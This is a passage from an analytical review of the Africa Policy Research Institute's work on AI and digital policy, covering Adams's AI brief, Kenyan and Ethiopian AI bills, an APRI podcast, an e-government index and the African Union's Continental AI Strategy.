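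The brief recommends that communities help decide how AI systems that affect them are designed and used, and that they receive "dividends" when developers use their data. It calls for ethical standards that reflect African priorities, including the protection of minorities and of diverse forms of knowledge. It also recommends that donors pay for inclusive infrastructure and long-term expertise in AI governance, while African states keep control of their own rules.

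The proposal for dividends is the most distinctive. It would address Aikins's complaint in APRI's 2021 series that foreign companies keep the value of African data. But Adams does not explain how to price the data, who counts as the community, or who would collect the money. The other proposals are sensible but general. She does not rank the proposals or estimate their costs, though doing so would help a finance ministry that cannot afford all six.

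Regional cooperation has made some progress. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that East African Community ministers had a draft regional AI strategy to consider in November 2026. Nothing indicates that APRI's brief influenced the draft.

The brief's summary cites Egypt's AI strategy in advising countries against "unfavourable foreign agreements", a warning that does not appear in the body. It is unclear whether Egypt is cited as a country that had signed such agreements or as one that was right to avoid them. The body names no agreement and is, if anything, favourable towards the strategy's emphasis on international partnerships, so the warning does not amount to a finding about Egypt.

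### Have the strategies become enforceable rules?

In 2025, Yilma and Wodajo found that only Ethiopia and Morocco had AI bills under way. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored twenty countries on a twelve-point scale. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with a budget, a law or a monitoring system.

Some governments have drafted the kind of law Adams advised against. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u report in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that the Ethiopian and Kenyan bills both adopt the EU's risk-based approach. They object that Europe designed its rules for mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Adams made a similar argument four years earlier, but theirs draws on actual bills.

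Kenya's bill would have created an AI commissioner with the power to register and audit systems. It provided for fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover, and prison terms of up to two years for offences such as harmful deepfakes. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October 2026 because it thought the penalties and compliance costs would drive out local developers. In December, Whitehead (2026) reported on the news site iAfrica, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that a committee had advised the Senate not to proceed until Kenya had a national AI policy. The concern for small firms resembles Adams's point about the GDPR, but she also wanted stronger protection for gig workers and click workers, which shelving the bill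 does not provide.

Some governments have set up institutions instead. In Ethiopia, a 2022 regulation gave the country's AI institute the power to regulate private AI research and development. The institute may also develop and sell its own AI products, so it can end up regulating its competitors. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026. *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) presents it as the first dedicated AI institution in an African country, although Ethiopia already had one.

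The lack of AI laws is not necessarily a failure. The OECD advises countries with weak regulators to strengthen existing laws, such as those on data and consumer protection, before writing new ones. But Yilma and Mutung'u point out that many African countries have passed data protection laws without setting up an oversight body or giving it enough money. Adams's remedy for abuses like those in the South African grants system depends on such bodies, and a new AI law would often rely on the same understaffed regulators.

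## 2023 to 2026: from digital policy to minerals and geopolitics

Adams's AI brief was the last item APRI filed under Africa's Digital Agenda, but APRI kept working on digital policy for another two years. It ran a podcast season about digitalisation from March 2023 to June 2024 and published an e-government index in July 2024. Neither is in the programme's feed. APRI files the podcast under its Executive Office, which handles management and partner relations.

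### The podcast

Most episodes of APRI's *The Africa Hour* cover one policy issue in one country and feature several experts with different views. Topics in the twelve-episode first season included Cabo Verde's plan to become a technology hub and Namibia's visas for remote workers. APRI's written notes give each episode's question and introduce the guests without drawing a conclusion.

Abimbola hosted the first episode, *Can African countries hold Big Tech accountable?* (APRI, 2023), which covered whether foreign technology companies obey local labour laws. His examples were Twitter's abrupt dismissal of its Accra staff and allegations that Meta's working conditions in Kenya were exploitative. The guests were the head of a Ghanaian network of technology hubs, a Mozilla Foundation programme officer and the founder of a company that promotes African technology talent. The notes list no trade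 unionist, labour lawyer or former employee of either company.

APRI's *Will Digital IDs Deliver for the Rwandan People?* (2023) examined whether Rwanda had the physical and legal infrastructure to support its planned identity cards, which would carry fingerprints and iris scans. About a billion people worldwide have no identity documents, half of them in sub-Saharan Africa, which makes it harder for governments to deliver services and grants. One guest, Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute, had co-written a paper on how digital IDs can help governments reach marginalised people. Another, Katelyn Cioffi of New York University, studies how biometric systems affect human rights. The misuse of grant recipients' data in South Africa suggests that legal infrastructure matters at least as much as physical infrastructure.

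The episode on AI came out on 22 February 2024. According to APRI's *Is Ethiopia Ready for the Artificial Intelligence Era?* (2024), Ethiopia was marketing itself as Africa's leader in AI and had some grounds for the claim. Developers in Addis Ababa had built parts of the humanoid robot Sophia, and start-ups were making apps for local languages. The government had a new AI institute and was preparing a national policy. APRI asked whether Ethiopia could become an AI power while avoiding ethical problems.

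Two of the three guests had a stake in the answer. Hruy Tsegaye co-founded iCog Labs, which APRI calls East Africa's first private AI and robotics company, though he had written a sceptical essay about AI's future in Africa. Taye Girma was deputy head of the state AI institute and helped write the policy. The third guest, Abdullahi Tsanni, was a science journalist. Because the state institute is both regulator and seller, an independent lawyer or rights researcher would have been a useful addition.

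Later evidence on Ethiopia is mixed. The French Treasury notes that it ranked 119th of 193 countries in a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI, and 13th in sub-Saharan Africa, although its position was improving each year. In April 2026 the state news agency, ENA, reported in *Ethiopia's AI Moment* that the AU had appointed Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed as its champion for AI and digital health. The ranking is better evidence of the government's readiness than the appointment, which is a sign of Ethiopia's political standing.

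### The e-government index

Goldmark, Alarcón and Denguezli (2024), in *What African countries can learn from the continent's top performers in e-government*, wanted to measure how well online public services work. The UN's e-government index also counts general conditions such as education. They therefore divided e-government into six functions:

- the front office, where people find information and submit requests
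- the back office, where officials process them
- protocols for exchanging data securely
- cloud services
- data centres
- the network

The indicators for these functions came from the UN index, a World Bank index of government technology and an Estonian cybersecurity index, all with data from 2022. The figures were rescaled to a common range and averaged with equal weights.

| Country | Front office | Back office | Protocols | Cloud | Network | Total | Rank |
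|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 95 | 97 | 37 | 100 | 85 | 83 | 1 |
| South Africa | 87 | 88 | 34 | 100 | 70 | 76 | 3 |
| Tunisia | 83 | 87 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 8 |
| Seychelles | 73 | 80 | 22 | 0 | 90 | 53 | 16 |

The scores don't always fit the case studies in the same brief. Tunisia gets 60 for cloud services, although its government "aspires to have a cloud, but does not yet". Seychelles gets zero, although it reportedly stores a massive amount of government data in the cloud. This difference accounts for 12 of the 17 points by which Tunisia leads Seychelles overall. Goldmark and colleagues credit Tunisia's lead partly to its data centres, but the index has no score for them. Mauritius, which they call the only African country with fully operational data exchange, scores lower on protocols than Tunisia, which was still debating which system to use. Tunisia's better cybersecurity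 might explain its higher protocol score.

The choice of countries is also a little odd. Goldmark and colleagues studied these four because they were the only African countries above the world average in the UN index. But judging by the ranks in their own index, at least one country they did not study did better than South Africa, and several did better than Tunisia. A government looking to copy the services that work best would want to know which countries these were.

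They advise first improving the services that people use, one function at a time, without waiting for every ministry to coordinate. The best example is Morocco, where agencies could not agree on a shared database of companies. A platform that cost $30,000 let each agency post the information it had, and a common business number was in use within three months. The whole process still took ten years, so the case is better evidence that this approach is cheap to start than that it is quick. Goldmark runs a consultancy, Just Results, and Denguezli works at its start-up ZGov. The author notes disclose these roles but not whether either firm sells the kind of system the brief recommends.

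AI is a small part of the brief. Goldmark and colleagues describe the facial recognition that Seychelles introduced at its border during the COVID-19 pandemic as "uniquely pioneering", but do not raise Adams's concern about systems not trained on African faces. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Efficient digital govt systems will help Africa meet 2030 single market goal* covered the brief mainly as a contribution to the AU's plan for a single digital market.

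### The African Union's AI strategy

A week before APRI's *Levels of e-government index* (2024) summarised these findings online, the African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra. The strategy sets out how African countries could use AI for development, build the infrastructure and skills this requires, and limit the harm. Its fifteen action areas include AI in public services, data and computing, technical safety standards, investment, and a larger African role in global negotiations.

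The AU wants member states to begin governing AI by enforcing and amending existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and competition. It then wants them to look for gaps, for example in the protection of gig workers, and write national AI strategies. The AU also proposes public registers of the AI systems in use in member states, and a regional ethics board to review plans for large new systems that could significantly affect African societies. Developers wouldn't have to submit their plans, because the strategy isn't binding.

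The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, which ends this month, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, training and fundraising. The AU plans a review in 2027 and will start the core projects in 2028. It also plans an African AI readiness index to track progress.

Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls the strategy non-binding guidance that could prepare the way for a binding regional agreement. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) welcomes it as a big step forward, but warns that its success depends on governments turning its principles into enforceable rules. Many have little money to do this, as *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) reports that national budgets set aside very little for AI. A treaty would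 not necessarily work faster. Akana and King'ori note in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that the Malabo Convention of 2014 came into force only in 2023, with its fifteenth ratification.

National strategies have spread since the AU adopted its own. The AU counted six countries with a dedicated AI strategy in mid-2024, and the OECD counted about 17 in April 2026. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the AU. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) presents the three countries as turning the AU's guidance into action, but Rwanda published its policy in 2023, before the guidance existed. The AU's list dates Algeria's disputed strategy to 2021 and describes it as under review, so the OECD's date of 2024 may refer to a revised version, in which case Adams did overlook the strategy in her 2022 brief.

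Adams is APRI's closest link to the AU strategy. She was one of the strategy's lead drafters, according to the Oxford Internet Institute and a profile of her by AI4D, a research programme on AI for development. The strategy recommends using the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which she helps lead, to support its implementation. It also shares many of the concerns in her APRI brief, including infrastructure, skills, cross-border data sharing, indigenous knowledge and gig work. But these concerns were common by 2024, and Adams also worked on them outside APRI, so the overlap is weak evidence that APRI influenced the AU.

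The two documents differ on regulation. Adams was wary of risk-based rules and of copying Europe, whereas the AU recommends risk-based regulation and lists the EU AI Act among the practices African governments should consider. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* cites Yilma and Wodajo's criticism that the strategy borrows frameworks from other regions without adapting them enough to African conditions. Adams was one of dozens of contributors to the strategy, which needed the approval of the continent's governments and was therefore likely to be more cautious than a brief by one author.

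APRI does not appear to have responded to the strategy. Its notes for the Ethiopian podcast episode link to an AU page about the strategy, but APRI published them five months before the AU adopted it. APRI's series of fourteen papers on ECOWAS, launched in May 2025, would have been a natural place to discuss what the strategy means for West Africa, but APRI describes the series' themes as governance, trade, industry, security and climate, with no mention of AI.

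### The end of the digital programme

APRI seems never to have announced the end of Africa's Digital Agenda, which may have lapsed gradually rather than closed on a particular date. Its latest digital publication is the July 2024 summary of the e-government index. From August 2024 to April 2026, none of the events, projects and publications that APRI listed under its own name had a title about AI or digital rules. By November 2026 the website had five programmes: Economy and Society, Just Green Technology Transition, Climate Transitions, Geopolitics and Geoeconomics, and Minerals and Development.

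The podcast changed direction too. When the first season ended in June 2024, APRI hoped to be back soon with a new one. The podcast returned in February 2026 with an episode on why Zambia exports copper but makes few products that use it. Episodes on steel in southern Africa and batteries in the Democratic Republic of Congo followed in April and May.

APRI has given no specific reason for dropping digital policy, but it has explained its general change of direction. It argues that the old relationship between donors and recipients is breaking down, and that African countries are negotiating its replacement with more partners than before. This is a good reason to study negotiations over minerals, but also over data, cloud services and AI, so it doesn't explain why APRI kept minerals and dropped digital policy.

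Some of the older ideas recur in the new programmes. Aikins's complaint about who keeps the value of African data is similar to the copper episode's question about who profits from Zambian ore. The green technology programme aims for African control over how technologies are "developed, adopted and governed", which is close to what APRI's earlier authors wanted for digital technology. Adams also counted raw materials as part of AI. The notes for the copper episode mention data centres among the metal's uses but treat copper as a matter of industrial policy.

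### Events with Germany and the EU

APRI continued to work with German and European policymakers without the digital programme. This work included a roundtable in January 2024 with Svenja Schulze, then Germany's development minister, though it is unclear whether digital policy was discussed. It also included webinars on Germany's feminist development policy in July 2024, on decolonising German diplomacy in February 2025, and on German cooperation with Ghana and Senegal in September 2025.

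APRI's main product on EU law is an interactive guide to the Critical Raw Materials Act, which aims to secure Europe's mineral supply and reduce its dependence on individual countries. The guide, which APRI dates to January 2025, covers the Act's support for Europe's "green, digital, and industrial transition", so digital technology appears as a reason for European demand. A companion guide explains the AU's own minerals strategy, which seeks to keep more processing and manufacturing in Africa. Reading the two together would help a negotiator see where European and African aims conflict.

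In December 2025 APRI held an event on Africa-Europe relations in a changing political order. In March 2026, after the session on the World Trade Organization, it held a meeting to introduce its partners to German and EU officials and organisations. APRI does not mention AI or digital regulation in its announcements of these events, though speakers may have raised them.

### A wider mission

APRI's aims now reach well beyond German and European policymaking. It wants to strengthen African governments in their partnerships, wherever they are negotiated, and to become a "truly global organisation". Its geopolitics programme works directly with governments, ECOWAS and the AU Commission.

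The new mission puts APRI in a more delicate position than the old one. Its largest funder, GIZ, belongs to a government that is the other party in some of these negotiations. Helping governments also doesn't always help their citizens, which matters a great deal for AI. A better negotiator might have won Ghana a share of the data from its medical drones, but a better deal with Huawei would not have made Uganda's opposition supporters safer from surveillance.
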